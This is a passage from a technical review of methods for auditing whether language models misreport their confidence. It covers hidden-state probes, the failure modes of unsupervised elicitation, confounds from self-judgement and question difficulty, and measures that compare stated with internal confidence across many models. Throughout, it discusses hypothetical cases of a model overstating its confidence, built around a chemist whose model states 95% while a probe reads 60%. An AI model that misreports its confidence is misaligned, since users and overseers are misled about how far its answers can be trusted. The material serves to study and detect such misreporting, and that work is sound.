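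Many features besides truth come in consistent pairs. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, there is a probe that tracks it and has the lowest possible loss. The probe sets p(yes) to 1 and p(no) to 0 when the feature is present and reverses them when it isn't, so both terms of the loss are zero. They also tested CCS on movie reviews, adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the random word. More realistic prompts, which mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, produced probes that predicted Alice's opinion.

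Later papers tried to repair or replace the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) normalises clusters of hidden states separately to remove distracting features. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) drops the probe and searches for labels that the model can predict from one another. It reports that this does no better than guessing when the concept isn't already prominent in the model.

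Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested many of these methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They also tested a probe trained on easy labeled statements comparing numbers, which is closer to what the auditor does, and found no method reliable. The easy-label probe did best at spotting malicious computer commands when the training data contained few or no malicious examples, but its AUROC was 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model and only 0.67 on an 8-billion one. On a mixture of maths solutions and political value statements, every method gave nearly as extreme scores for the political statements, which had no right answer, as for the maths, and an auditor would have mistaken those scores for confidence.

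CCS is a poor fit for measuring confidence because it is designed to push the probe towards extreme answers. A probe that gives 0.6 to "Yes" and 0.4 to "No" is consistent but has a loss of 0.16, while one that gives 1 and 0 has a loss of zero.

### What a successful probe might be picking up

Even a labeled probe with a good AUROC may have learned something other than the model's confidence. Some questions are harder than others, and hidden states carry plenty of information about the question, so the probe may predict success from features of the question instead. In the programming study, prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657. The study therefore also ran a version of the probe after subtracting from each number in the hidden state the part that length predicts linearly. Topic and wording can also predict success, and in one audit of Qwen models, baselines built on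 word counts matched the probes.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by training probes on one model's hidden states to predict whether a different model would answer the same question correctly. If the target model's own states hold private information about its chances of being right, these probes should do worse than probes trained on those states.

On the full test sets, a probe trained on a model's own hidden states mostly predicted the model's correctness no better than one trained on another model's hidden states. The two probes did equally well on maths for all three main models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters each, and on factual questions for two of the three. One reason is that models tend to fail on the same questions: any two of them agreed on correctness about 80% of the time for facts and 75% for maths. When the researchers looked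 only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, using a model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5% on facts, though both probes did much worse there than on the full set. It still gave no advantage on maths.

These probes are applied to the question before the model answers, so a probe applied after the answer may pick up more private information. Even so, the chemist's 60% could mostly measure how hard such questions are for models in general.

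Right answers may also be shorter or more fluently worded, and a probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the answer can use that. *LUMOS* trains on one right and one wrong answer to each question, which removes the question's difficulty as a clue but not the length or wording of the answers.

### When correctness and the model's own judgement conflict

A probe trained to predict whether a model's answer is correct may instead learn to predict whether the model would say it is correct. When asked, the model is usually right about this, so the two predictions match on most answers, and those answers can't be used to tell which one the probe learned.

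Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found a way to tell whether a probe reads an answer's correctness or the model's own judgement of it. Lu took eight answers to each question from four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on maths problems and on questions about film actors. For each question with both right and wrong answers, Lu paired one of each. In a separate turn for each answer, Lu asked the model, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu kept a pair only if the model gave "Yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers.

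Right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses help distinguish a probe that tracks correctness from one that tracks the model's self-judgement. The first should score the right answers higher, and the second should score the wrong ones higher.

Lu first built a simple probe by subtracting the average hidden state of wrong answers from that of right answers. The hidden states came from the last token of each answer, before the model had seen the request to judge it, and the fitting did not use the model's self-judgements. Yet when Lu fitted the probe on maths and tested it on films, or the reverse, it tended to rank wrong answers that the model had endorsed above right answers that it had rejected. This happened in all eight cases, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

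To separate the two influences, Lu averaged the hidden states within each of the four groups. Writing R or W for right or wrong, and Y or N for the model's verdict, the directions are

self-judgement = ½ [(RY − RN) + (WY − WN)]

correctness = ½ [(RY − WY) + (RN − WN)]

The correctness and self-judgement components add up to RY − WN, the difference between right answers the model endorses and wrong answers it rejects. Under a simple linear model of the hidden states, wrong answers the model endorses score higher along this difference than right answers it rejects exactly when the self-judgement component is larger than the correctness component.

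The table gives each direction's AUROC on its own task, measured on the conflict cases in the subject it was not fitted on. The fitting subject is listed first.

| Model | Self-judgement direction, maths to films | Self-judgement direction, films to maths | Correctness direction, maths to films | Correctness direction, films to maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.670 | 0.300 | 0.368 |
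| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.572 | 0.222 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708 | 0.781 | 0.286 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.928 | 0.776 | 0.167 | 0.441 |

Every correctness figure is below 0.5, so even the direction built to isolate correctness tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones. The same happened within individual subjects in seven of eight cases, all except Llama on maths, and on two further question sets that Lu had not used for fitting. The difference between the two directions remained after adjusting for answer likelihood and length, and it did not appear with shuffled labels or random directions.

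Lu selected cases where a firm verdict conflicted with correctness, so we can't infer from the results how often a probe goes wrong on ordinary answers, where the two mostly agree. The results are also differences between averages, and a more flexible probe fitted to the task might do better.

This partly helps the auditor, because a probe that follows the model's own judgement is closer to the model's estimate than one that follows the truth. But then the auditor can't read the 60% as a 60% chance of being right, and the probe will miss errors that the model judges to be correct. Lu also points out that the signal may reflect commitment to an answer as much as assessment of it.

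### A probe that rises when the model sticks to its answer

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) seems to have found commitment in one model. Tran trained a probe on the model's first answers to trivia questions, froze it, and applied it again after the user had sent a second message. In that message, the user might ask the model to answer again, agree with the model, or give it a right or wrong answer.

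Of 200 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, 81 were wrong both at first and after the user asked again without giving new evidence. The probe's estimate for these answers nevertheless rose by 0.38 on average, while P(True) barely moved. The estimate rose by 0.64 when the user supplied the correct answer and the model switched to it, and fell when the user talked the model out of a correct answer. The probe seemed to follow the model's current answer. After attempts at persuasion, the probe's AUROC on held-out questions dropped from 0.848 to 0.649.

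When Tran scored the probe on the same questions that trained it, its output rose on stubborn errors in all 24 combinations of model and question set. After Tran refitted it so that it never saw the test questions, the rise held up on only two of the six models. It shrank slightly, to 0.32, on Qwen2.5-7B, and a smaller rise remained on Llama-3-8B. On three of the other four models, between 29% and 59% of probes trained on shuffled labels had produced at least as large a rise as the real one.

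Overfitting is a likely explanation. A probe that has memorised its training answers scores the wrong ones near zero, so almost any change in the hidden state raises those scores.

The finding is fairly solid for one model, and the way it shrank is a good reason to use held-out questions and shuffled labels. The finding also gives the auditor a reason to apply a probe at the same point in the conversation where its training data came from. If the chemist asks "are you sure?" and the model repeats itself, a higher reading may reflect only the repetition.

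### When the training questions are too easy

A probe needs wrong answers in its training data to learn how to detect them. Strong models make few mistakes on questions that people can grade easily, and a probe trained on nearly all right answers will predict that every answer is right.

Hager and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 easy questions, on which their models were right more than 90% of the time. As a remedy, they temporarily damaged the model, either with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network's attention layers, or with unlearning, which trains the model to do worse on chosen questions. They trained the probe on the damaged model's hidden states and mistakes, then applied it to the intact model. They had no hard questions to tune with, so they chose the amount of damage that made the probe's estimates on easy questions vary the most.

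Llama-3.1-8B got 24.7% of graduate-level science questions right. On this test, the ordinary probe had an ECE of 0.551 when applied after the answer. Dropout reduced the ECE to 0.179 and the Brier score from 0.494 to 0.227. Across 12 combinations of model, test and position, dropout improved the Brier score in 11 and unlearning improved it in 10. Ranking hardly improved, and AUROC fell in half of the dropout cases, including the one above, where it went from 0.685 to 0.624.

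The repaired probe's Brier score is worse than the 0.186 obtained by giving every answer a confidence of 24.7%, the model's overall accuracy on these questions. Damage mostly lowers the estimates to a more sensible level, but it can lower them too far. On easy school science questions, dropout raised the same model's ECE from 0.054 to 0.199. Since the model was right 93% of the time, most of that error must be underconfidence.

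An auditor who trains the probe on easy questions gets high readings on hard ones and will overlook cases where the model overstates its confidence. An auditor who uses dropout may see overstatement on easy questions where there is none.

### Decodable does not mean believed

Even if the probe is accurate and well calibrated, a philosopher could object that finding information in the model doesn't make it the model's estimate. A quiz contestant's heart rate might predict their mistakes quite well, but it isn't their opinion of their answers, and they wouldn't be misreporting anything if they said "95%" with a racing heart.

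*Are language models rational?* (2024) gives one basis for the objection. A model's internal states could represent things about the world without being beliefs, because a belief is a kind of representation that is defective if it isn't true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that an internal representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Training a probe on correctness directly targets accuracy, but it doesn't address use, which requires the model to draw on the representation in working out what to write.

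The best way to test whether a model uses what a probe reads is to change the representation and see whether behaviour changes. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. They calculated the difference between the average hidden states for 25 correct answers given with high confidence and 25 given with low confidence, then added this direction to the model's hidden states on 500 other questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. They estimate that about two thirds of the effect came through changes in the probabilities the model gave to its options, and about a quarter through a change in how readily it abstained at a given confidence.

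This is good evidence that something like confidence inside the model affects its behavior. It doesn't validate the auditor's probe, though, because Kumaran and colleagues built their direction from output probabilities instead of correctness labels. They also defined high confidence as a large margin between the best answer and *abstaining*, so moving along that direction should be expected to change how often the model abstains. The auditor would have to repeat the experiment with the probe's own weights, w, and check whether the stated confidence changes too.

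Alternatively, the auditor could make no claim about what the model believes and say only that its hidden state held information that would have supported a better number than 95%. That may be enough for a chemist deciding whether to run the experiment, but it doesn't justify calling the 95% a misreport.

### Controls before the gap counts

| Control | What a failure suggests |
| --- | --- |
| Test on new questions, with the layer and the penalty already fixed | The probe memorised its training set |
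| Retrain many times on shuffled labels | The pattern comes from the fitting procedure |
| Compare with classifiers that see only length, topic or wording | Surface features explain the result |
| Train the same kind of probe on another model's hidden states | The probe measures how hard the question is for models generally |
| Score right-but-rejected and wrong-but-endorsed answers | The probe follows self-judgement, so its output isn't a chance of being right |
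| Check calibration on labeled questions as hard as the target, in the same prompt and at the same token and turn | The size of the gap is unreliable |
| Include questions with no right answer | Extreme scores don't indicate confidence |
| Push hidden states along w, and along random directions of the same length | The model may not use what the probe decodes |

If the chemist's probe is badly calibrated, the 35-point gap is worthless, although the probe may still help choose which answers to check first. If another model's hidden states predict success just as well, 60% could still be a fair estimate of the chance that compound A is right. The stated 95% would then look overconfident, but the auditor would have no evidence that the model had computed a lower figure.

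## Measuring the gap and how large it is in ordinary models

The chemist's model gave a stated confidence of 95%, and the probe gave 60%. How worrying this 35-point gap is depends partly on how common similar gaps are in models that nobody suspects of misleading anyone. If an ordinary model produces one on a third of questions, the chemist's case is not unusual.

Researchers have compared stated and internal confidence in dozens of models. They don't all measure the gap the same way, and which of two models looks more faithful can depend on the measure.

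### Five measures that can disagree

Write s for the stated confidence in an answer and c for the internal reading of the same answer, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For n answers, the usual measures are:

- Correlation, r = Σ(s − s̄)(c − c̄) / √[Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(c − c̄)²], where the bars mark averages. It is 1 when the two rise and fall together in a straight line, and 0 when they have no such relation. Spearman's version uses ranks instead of values.
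- Distance, Σ|s − c| / n, which is the average size of the gap in either direction.
- Signed mean gap, Σ(s − c) / n, which is positive if the model overstates its internal confidence on average.
- The faithfulness score, 1 − Σ|s − c| / n. For answers in prose, s is a judge's score for how decisive the wording sounds.
- cMFG, short for conditional mean faithfulness generation. It takes the average faithfulness score at each level of internal confidence, then averages across the levels, giving each the same weight.

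*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) credits the last two to a 2024 paper by Yona and others, and divides the confidence levels into ten equal bins.

Suppose a model answers six open-ended questions, with an internal confidence of 0.9 for four of the answers, 0.5 for the fifth and 0.1 for the sixth. The measures rate three ways of reporting that confidence as follows.

| | States 0.9 every time | States half its internal confidence | States it roughly backwards |
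| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four answers with internal confidence 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| One answer with internal confidence 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| One answer with internal confidence 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Correlation | Undefined | 1.00 | −0.93 |
| Distance | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Signed mean gap | +0.20 | −0.35 | 0.00 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| cMFG | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

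The constant report has the smallest distance, but readers can't use it to pick out the doubtful answers. They can do that perfectly with the halved report, though it is 35 points too low on average. The backwards report is the worst of the three, yet its signed mean gap is zero because four understatements of 0.3 cancel overstatements of 0.4 and 0.8.

The constant report gets a better faithfulness score than the halved one, but a worse cMFG. Four of the six answers have the same internal confidence, so that level counts four times in the faithfulness score and only once in cMFG. A model whose internal confidence is usually high can therefore get a good faithfulness score just by always expressing high confidence, but it can't get a good cMFG that way.

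cMFG has a weakness of its own. Suppose internal confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A model that always sounds certain gets 0.5, because its faithfulness on each answer is simply its internal confidence. A model that chooses its level of certainty at random gets 0.67, and one that reports 50% for everything gets 0.75. Neither tells the user anything, so a cMFG of 0.7 is not much of an achievement unless the correlation is good too.

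The five measures need no answer key if the internal reading doesn't need one. Token probabilities and sampling agreement require no answers, but a correctness probe needs answers to its training questions. ECE, the Brier score and AUROC need the correct answers to the test questions.

Correlation also works when the two readings are on different scales, so an auditor can use it with semantic entropy. The other four measures only make sense if s and c estimate the same probability. Putting them on a common scale often means calibrating them on labeled questions, which can itself create agreement between them.

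Researchers have made this comparison before. In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) found that the rank correlation between stated certainty and token probability averaged 0.42 for GPT-4 and about zero for two small open models. Ni and colleagues (2024) contributed to a related dispute over whether stated confidence is better than token-based estimates. Liu and colleagues describe the evidence as conflicting.

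### Thirty open models

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, published in August 2026. They tested 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, nearly all with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. They used eight classification tasks, including grammar, paraphrase, cause and effect and general knowledge, with at most 200 questions per task. For each question, the model picked an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers divided the rating by ten and compared it with the token probability of the chosen option.

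They first averaged stated confidence and internal confidence separately over all the questions in each setting, meaning one model on one task with one prompt. Across settings, the two averages had a correlation of 0.48. They then computed the correlation across individual questions within each setting, and its mean was only 0.135. With a correlation that low, one kind of confidence accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other.

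The higher figure is misleading because instruction-tuned models had both higher stated confidence and higher token probabilities than base models, which is enough to produce a correlation when both kinds are in the same plot. The correlation was −0.005 among tuned models alone and 0.26 among base models alone. An auditor looking at a single answer needs the figure for individual questions.

| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
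| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation across setting averages | 0.26 | −0.005 |
| Mean correlation across questions | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Mean distance | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |
| Average token probability of chosen option | 0.57 to 0.60 | 0.88 |
| ECE of token probability | 0.13 to 0.14 | 0.29 |

Tuning changed calibration most clearly. It also raised the correlation across questions slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.054), and the increase in distance was only just significant (p = 0.044).

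The last two rows are a problem for using the gap to detect overconfidence. In tuned models, the token probabilities were about as badly calibrated as the stated confidence, and when both are too high by the same amount, the gap is zero.

The prompts may partly explain the contrast between base and tuned models. The base models' prompts included two worked examples with middling confidence ratings, such as 5 and 6, which probably kept the models' own ratings moderate. Zhang and colleagues chose those ratings partly because they gave good correlations. Terranova and colleagues, who tested 23 model variants with different prompts, found that instruction tuning consistently *improved* the calibration of stated confidence. They attributed this to tuned models following the requested format better.

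A wider spread of ratings went with a higher correlation, but also with a larger distance. Newer models weren't always better. The correlation averaged 0.34 for Qwen2.5 and 0.22 for the later Qwen3, whose ratings were more bunched together. In a test on three models, adding a sentence of praise before the question raised the average rating from 8.4 to 8.8 and cut the correlation from 0.27 to 0.13.

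For free-text answers, Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, reversing the sign so that a positive correlation means agreement. Among the tuned Llama and Mistral models, the correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on trivia and from −0.02 to 0.25 on questions about a passage of text. The same model can look reasonably faithful or not faithful at all, depending on the type of question.

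### An audit of five Qwen models

With this many measures, prompts and readings to choose from, researchers can usually find one that supports their hypothesis. To guard against this, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) fixed their hypotheses and pass marks in advance for *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on six sets of 500 questions, three on factual recall and three on maths.

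For each question, they recorded the model's stated confidence, its agreement across ten sampled answers, and a probe's prediction. The probe used the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict inconsistency rather than error, specifically whether the ten answers would vary in meaning more than the median for that model and question set.

Raw stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.086 with the probe. But stated confidence was also inconsistent across the three formats in which Ghosh and colleagues asked for it: a percentage, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2. They had required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between formats. The correlation was 0.13 between percentages and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices, and −0.07 between percentages and choices.

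About 87% of the stated confidence levels were 90% or higher. Under the scoring rule, a model should answer whenever it is more than 67% sure, but models declined to answer in 27% of the cases where they had stated at least 90% confidence. Because stated confidence is this unstable, a low correlation between it and the probe doesn't show which of the two is inaccurate.

Another problem is that the probe probably responds partly to the kind of question, such as whether it is about somebody obscure. Ghosh and colleagues compared the probe with a simple classifier given only weighted counts of the words in the question. At the earliest layer where the probe became informative, it failed to beat the classifier in 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual question set, and in 12 of 24 combinations overall. It did beat the classifier at its best layer, but the analysis included only combinations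 where it did so.

### Good calibration can hide a poor report

For 842 test questions, Ghosh and colleagues had all three readings and the correct answers. The models got 28% of them right. To compare the readings, they split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averaged over the answers, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the squared difference between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, averaged in the same way. It is high when accuracy varies widely between bins. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20, for all three readings.

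| | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence is the best of the three on ECE but the worst on the other two measures. Its calibrated scores stayed close to the models' overall success rate, and in nine of ten combinations of model and question set they never went above 0.5. This keeps the calibration error low but does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Sampling agreement had twice the resolution but took roughly ten times as much computation.

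### A ten-to-one excess of hedging that mostly wasn't there

Taken at face value, the audit also shows that these models understate their confidence ten times as often as they overstate it. Ghosh and colleagues called a reading high if it was above 0.5 and low otherwise. Among 831 questions, they counted 90 cases of "excessive hedging", where stated confidence was low and sampling agreement was high, and nine cases of the reverse, "performative certainty".

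Ghosh and colleagues explain that the 0.5 cut-off produced most of this. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, calibrated stated confidence never rose above 0.5, so performative certainty was impossible whatever the gap. All nine cases of it came from the remaining combination. All 90 cases of excessive hedging came from two combinations. Under this cut-off, a stated confidence of 0.48 with a sampling agreement of 0.52 would count as excessive hedging, though the gap is only 4 points, while a stated 0.49 with an agreement of 0.10 would count as no mismatch, though the gap is 39 points.

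Without the cut-off, stated confidence minus sampling agreement averaged −0.006, with a standard deviation of 0.114. This almost certainly doesn't measure what the models told anyone, so the near-zero average is not good evidence that they report their confidence accurately.

Ghosh and colleagues don't specify which version of the scores they averaged. The rest of the analysis uses stated confidence after calibration against correct answers, and the low ECEs suggest that sampling agreement was calibrated too. If so, calibration almost guarantees a mean gap near zero. Suppose a model states 95% confidence for every answer and is right 28% of the time. Calibration replaces each 95% with 28%. Calibrated sampling agreement also averages about 28%, so the mean gap is about zero, even though users saw 95% on every answer.

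Calibration had a similar effect on the correlation between stated confidence and the probe. Ghosh and colleagues calibrated each combination separately, and the pooled correlation rose from 0.086 to 0.83. They attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between the combinations, because after calibration both readings are low on hard question sets and high on easy ones. As in the shoe-size example, a third factor produces the correlation. Here that factor is difficulty, and calibration added it to both readings by using the labels.

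The auditor should therefore compute the gap from the number the user saw, because calibrating that number first would replace the one being audited. It is reasonable to calibrate the internal reading, since the auditor wants a good estimate of the model's chances of being correct.

### Faithfulness scores for answers in prose

Most users never ask for a percentage, so Liu and colleagues measured how confident ordinary answers sound. A judge model split each answer into claims and scored the decisiveness of each from 0 to 1. They measured internal confidence as the share of 20 further samples that supported the claim, counting unclear cases as half. On short answers, the judge's scores correlated fairly well with human ratings of the same hedges (0.67).

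Across ten datasets, the 16 models had average cMFG scores between 0.36 and 0.54 when the prompt didn't mention uncertainty. A model that always sounded certain would score about 0.5. The models came close to doing this, and many expressed no uncertainty even when their samples disagreed widely. When they were asked to express uncertainty, using the best of several prompts for each dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. This is still below the 0.67 that random decisiveness would score if internal confidence were evenly spread.

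These scores are based on what people take a hedge to mean, but a model might use "probably" in its own way and still use it consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* applies the more lenient standard of consistency to 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each model and hedge, it averages the sampling agreement of the sentences containing that hedge and uses this average to predict the agreement of new sentences.

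GPT-5's hedges predicted its sampling agreement with an average error of 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from a different dataset. If the chemist learned what GPT-5 means by "probably" from trivia questions and applied it to protein binding, the estimate of sampling agreement could easily be off by a quarter of the scale.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12. But the average agreement was nearly the same for all its hedges, so the errors were small even though the hedges conveyed little. Models tended to rank their hedges in the same order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from counting "no hedge at all" as a hedge. Without it, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

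### Reasoning models

A reasoning model expresses doubt throughout its reasoning as well as in its answer. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored how decisive each reasoning step was and compared that score with three measures of the model's internal confidence in the step. The first combined token probabilities, using hidden states to estimate how earlier steps affect later ones. The second used only the probabilities of the most likely tokens. For the third, they restarted the model ten times from just before the step and counted how often it continued consistently.

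They also changed the faithfulness score. Reasoning models' internal confidence often falls in a narrow range, which leaves many of cMFG's fixed bins empty. Their version, cMFG*, averages over each model's actual range.

The table gives averages over five question sets, which range from legal reasoning to olympiad maths. Each gap is the average decisiveness minus the average internal confidence. Average decisiveness was 0.717 for DeepSeek-R1-8B and 0.628 for QwQ-32B.

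| Internal reading | DeepSeek-R1-8B: mean gap | DeepSeek-R1-8B: cMFG* | QwQ-32B: mean gap | QwQ-32B: cMFG* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities combined using hidden states | −0.013 | 0.771 | −0.185 | 0.734 |
| Probabilities of the likeliest tokens | −0.049 | 0.784 | −0.066 | 0.759 |
| Consistency of resampled steps | +0.035 | 0.660 | −0.132 | 0.674 |

For DeepSeek-R1-8B, even the direction of the gap depends on which reading is used. QwQ-32B's stated confidence is lower than all three readings suggest, by 7 to 19 points. The middle row needs particular caution because Gani and colleagues convert that reading to a 0-to-1 scale by dividing it by 8 and capping the result at 1. The converted value isn't a probability, and a different divisor would have produced a different gap.

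Over whole reasoning traces, decisiveness had an average rank correlation of 0.63 with the reading based on the most likely token, but 0.10 with resampling.

The cMFG* scores aren't comparable with the cMFG scores for ordinary models, even though they look better. If a model's internal confidence only ranges from 0.6 to 0.9, a constant 0.75 would get a cMFG* of about 0.92 on single-step answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model that was almost always decisive and internally confident, had the highest scores in the study. On olympiad maths, its decisiveness averaged 0.97 and its cMFG* was at least 0.90 on both token-based readings.

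Training that same model on two million reasoning traces lowered its scores on olympiad maths to about 0.78, and training a Llama model on them had a similar effect. On graduate-level questions, Llama's cMFG* fell from 0.82 to 0.53 when internal confidence was measured using hidden states. The trained models hesitated and corrected themselves more often while their token-based confidence stayed high, so on these measures they became less faithful because they sounded too doubtful.

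This may reflect the style of reasoning traces more than honesty. Writing "wait, let me check that" is a useful step in solving a problem, and a model may give those words very high token probabilities. Gani and colleagues also scored the working rather than a stated confidence in the final answer, so their results don't show whether the chemist should believe a reasoning model's stated confidence of 95%.

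### Other languages, and images

Most of these studies used English. Terranova and colleagues tested seven languages in November 2026 and found the same order in multiple-choice answers, with token probability best calibrated, followed by sampling agreement, hedges and stated percentages. English was significantly better calibrated than every other language except French. When they removed the answer options and tested a smaller group of tuned models, hedges were better calibrated than token probability, with an ECE of 0.49 compared with 0.54. Both errors are very large, so this result is not a good reason to rely on hedges.

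A model's stated confidence can become less well calibrated than its internal confidence in languages with less training text. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, compared stated confidence with token probability in seven models on exam questions in English and 16 African languages. The two were about equally well calibrated in English. In the African languages, stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.56, compared with 0.43 for token probability.

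Grimbly used separate prompts for the two readings, and on the African-language questions they led to the same option only 73% of the time. For the other 27%, subtracting one confidence from the other would compare confidence in two different answers. The extra calibration error remained when Grimbly kept only the questions with matching options, so the mismatch doesn't account for all of it. But the token probabilities were a weak basis for comparison in the African languages, where their AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.82 in English.

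With images, the gap can stay small while a model fails completely. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two models with about 2 billion parameters each on 100 photographs of food, clean and in 18 degraded versions. Qwen2-VL stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, and the other model rarely gave a number.

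When the photographs were moderately damaged, Qwen2-VL's token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did. With strong glare, for example, the AUROC was 0.91 for token probabilities and 0.69 for stated confidence. Some of the larger differences are based on very little data. The model got 99 of the 100 clean photographs right, so the AUROC for that condition depends on a single error.

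In very dark photographs, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, while its stated confidence fell by 3 points and its token probability by 6. The gap between the two confidence measures therefore changed by about 3 points, and an auditor watching only that gap would have missed the drop in accuracy.

### What to expect from a model with no reason to mislead

A small instruction-tuned model answering multiple-choice questions will probably state mostly high confidence that varies little. Its stated confidence will probably differ from the token probability by about 27 points on average, and the correlation between the two across questions will probably be 0.1 to 0.2. When a model answers in prose and isn't asked to express uncertainty, a cMFG of 0.4 to 0.5 is normal. The direction of the average gap is harder to predict, because tuned models' token probabilities are often too high as well.

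By that standard, the chemist's 35-point gap is only slightly above average. Gaps of this size are common in these studies, even though nobody tried to make the models misreport their confidence. The comparison is rough because the 27-point figure is based on token probabilities, while the chemist's auditor used a probe trained on correctness. None of these studies reports how raw gaps from such a probe are distributed.

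To check whether a 35-point gap is unusual for this model, the auditor can take the same two readings, with the same prompt, on a few hundred routine chemistry questions and count how many answers have a gap at least that large. If 30 in every 100 do, the chemist's answer doesn't stand out. If only one in 100 does, the auditor has something to explain, though the gap alone doesn't show that the model misreported its confidence.

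Borrowing a baseline from the published studies is riskier, because most of them cover open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The exceptions, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, appear mainly in work on hedges, where researchers measured internal confidence by how well sampled answers agreed and couldn't look at hidden states. Stronger models may report their confidence better. In 2024, GPT-4 showed a much higher correlation between stated and internal confidence than the small models tested with it, and Smolin and Wilder found that a single stated probability captured most of what the best models' other answers revealed about their beliefs. If that holds for the chemist's model, a 35-point gap could be rare for it, and a baseline from 7-billion-parameter models would wrongly make the gap look normal.

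## What disagreement proves when no answers are known

Even if a 35-point gap turns out to be rare for the chemist's model, the auditor can't yet say that either figure is wrong. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, and the chemist's answer belongs both to the group with a stated confidence of 95% and to the group with a probe reading of 60%. A group that is nearly always right can contain a few answers that are much less likely to be right than the rest.

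Over many answers, though, some patterns of disagreement can occur only if at least one of the two scores is miscalibrated. An auditor can find these patterns without knowing any of the correct answers.

### Three patterns of disagreement

The table describes a large, hypothetical set of ungraded questions split into two equal halves. Each cell in the middle columns gives the stated confidence, followed by the probe's reading.

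| Pattern | First half | Second half | Average size of gap | Smallest possible sum of the two calibration errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady report | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Mismatched averages | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Swapped halves | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The steady report is 60% for every answer, while the internal score is 90% for the first half and 30% for the second, so every answer has a gap of 30 points. Both scores are calibrated if the model gets 90% of the first half and 30% of the second half right, because its overall accuracy is then 60%. The report doesn't discriminate between the halves, and it could still be a misreport if the model's own computation supported 90% and 30%.

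With mismatched averages, stated confidence is always 0.9 and the probe averages 0.6. The model has only one overall accuracy, a, and it can't equal both. The calibration error of the stated confidence is |0.9 − a|, and the probe's is at least |0.6 − a|, so

|0.9 − a| + |0.6 − a| ≥ 0.3

If the model is right 90% of the time, all of the error is in the probe's score, but if it is right 60% of the time, all of the error could be in the stated confidence. At 75%, each score is off by at least 15 points, and at 50%, the two errors add up to at least 50 points. The scores alone give no reason to think any of these cases is more likely than the others.

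Suppose the model's stated confidence is 0.9 on the first half of the questions and 0.3 on the second, and the probe's scores are the reverse. Both average 0.6, so comparing averages doesn't reveal the disagreement. But the stated confidence is calibrated only if the model gets 90% of the first half right, and the probe is calibrated only if the model gets 30% of it right. The scores differ by 0.6 in each half, so their calibration errors must add up to at least 0.6, whatever the model's accuracy.

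The first two patterns have the same average gap, but only one contains a contradiction, so the auditor has to look at how the two scores vary together.

### The general condition

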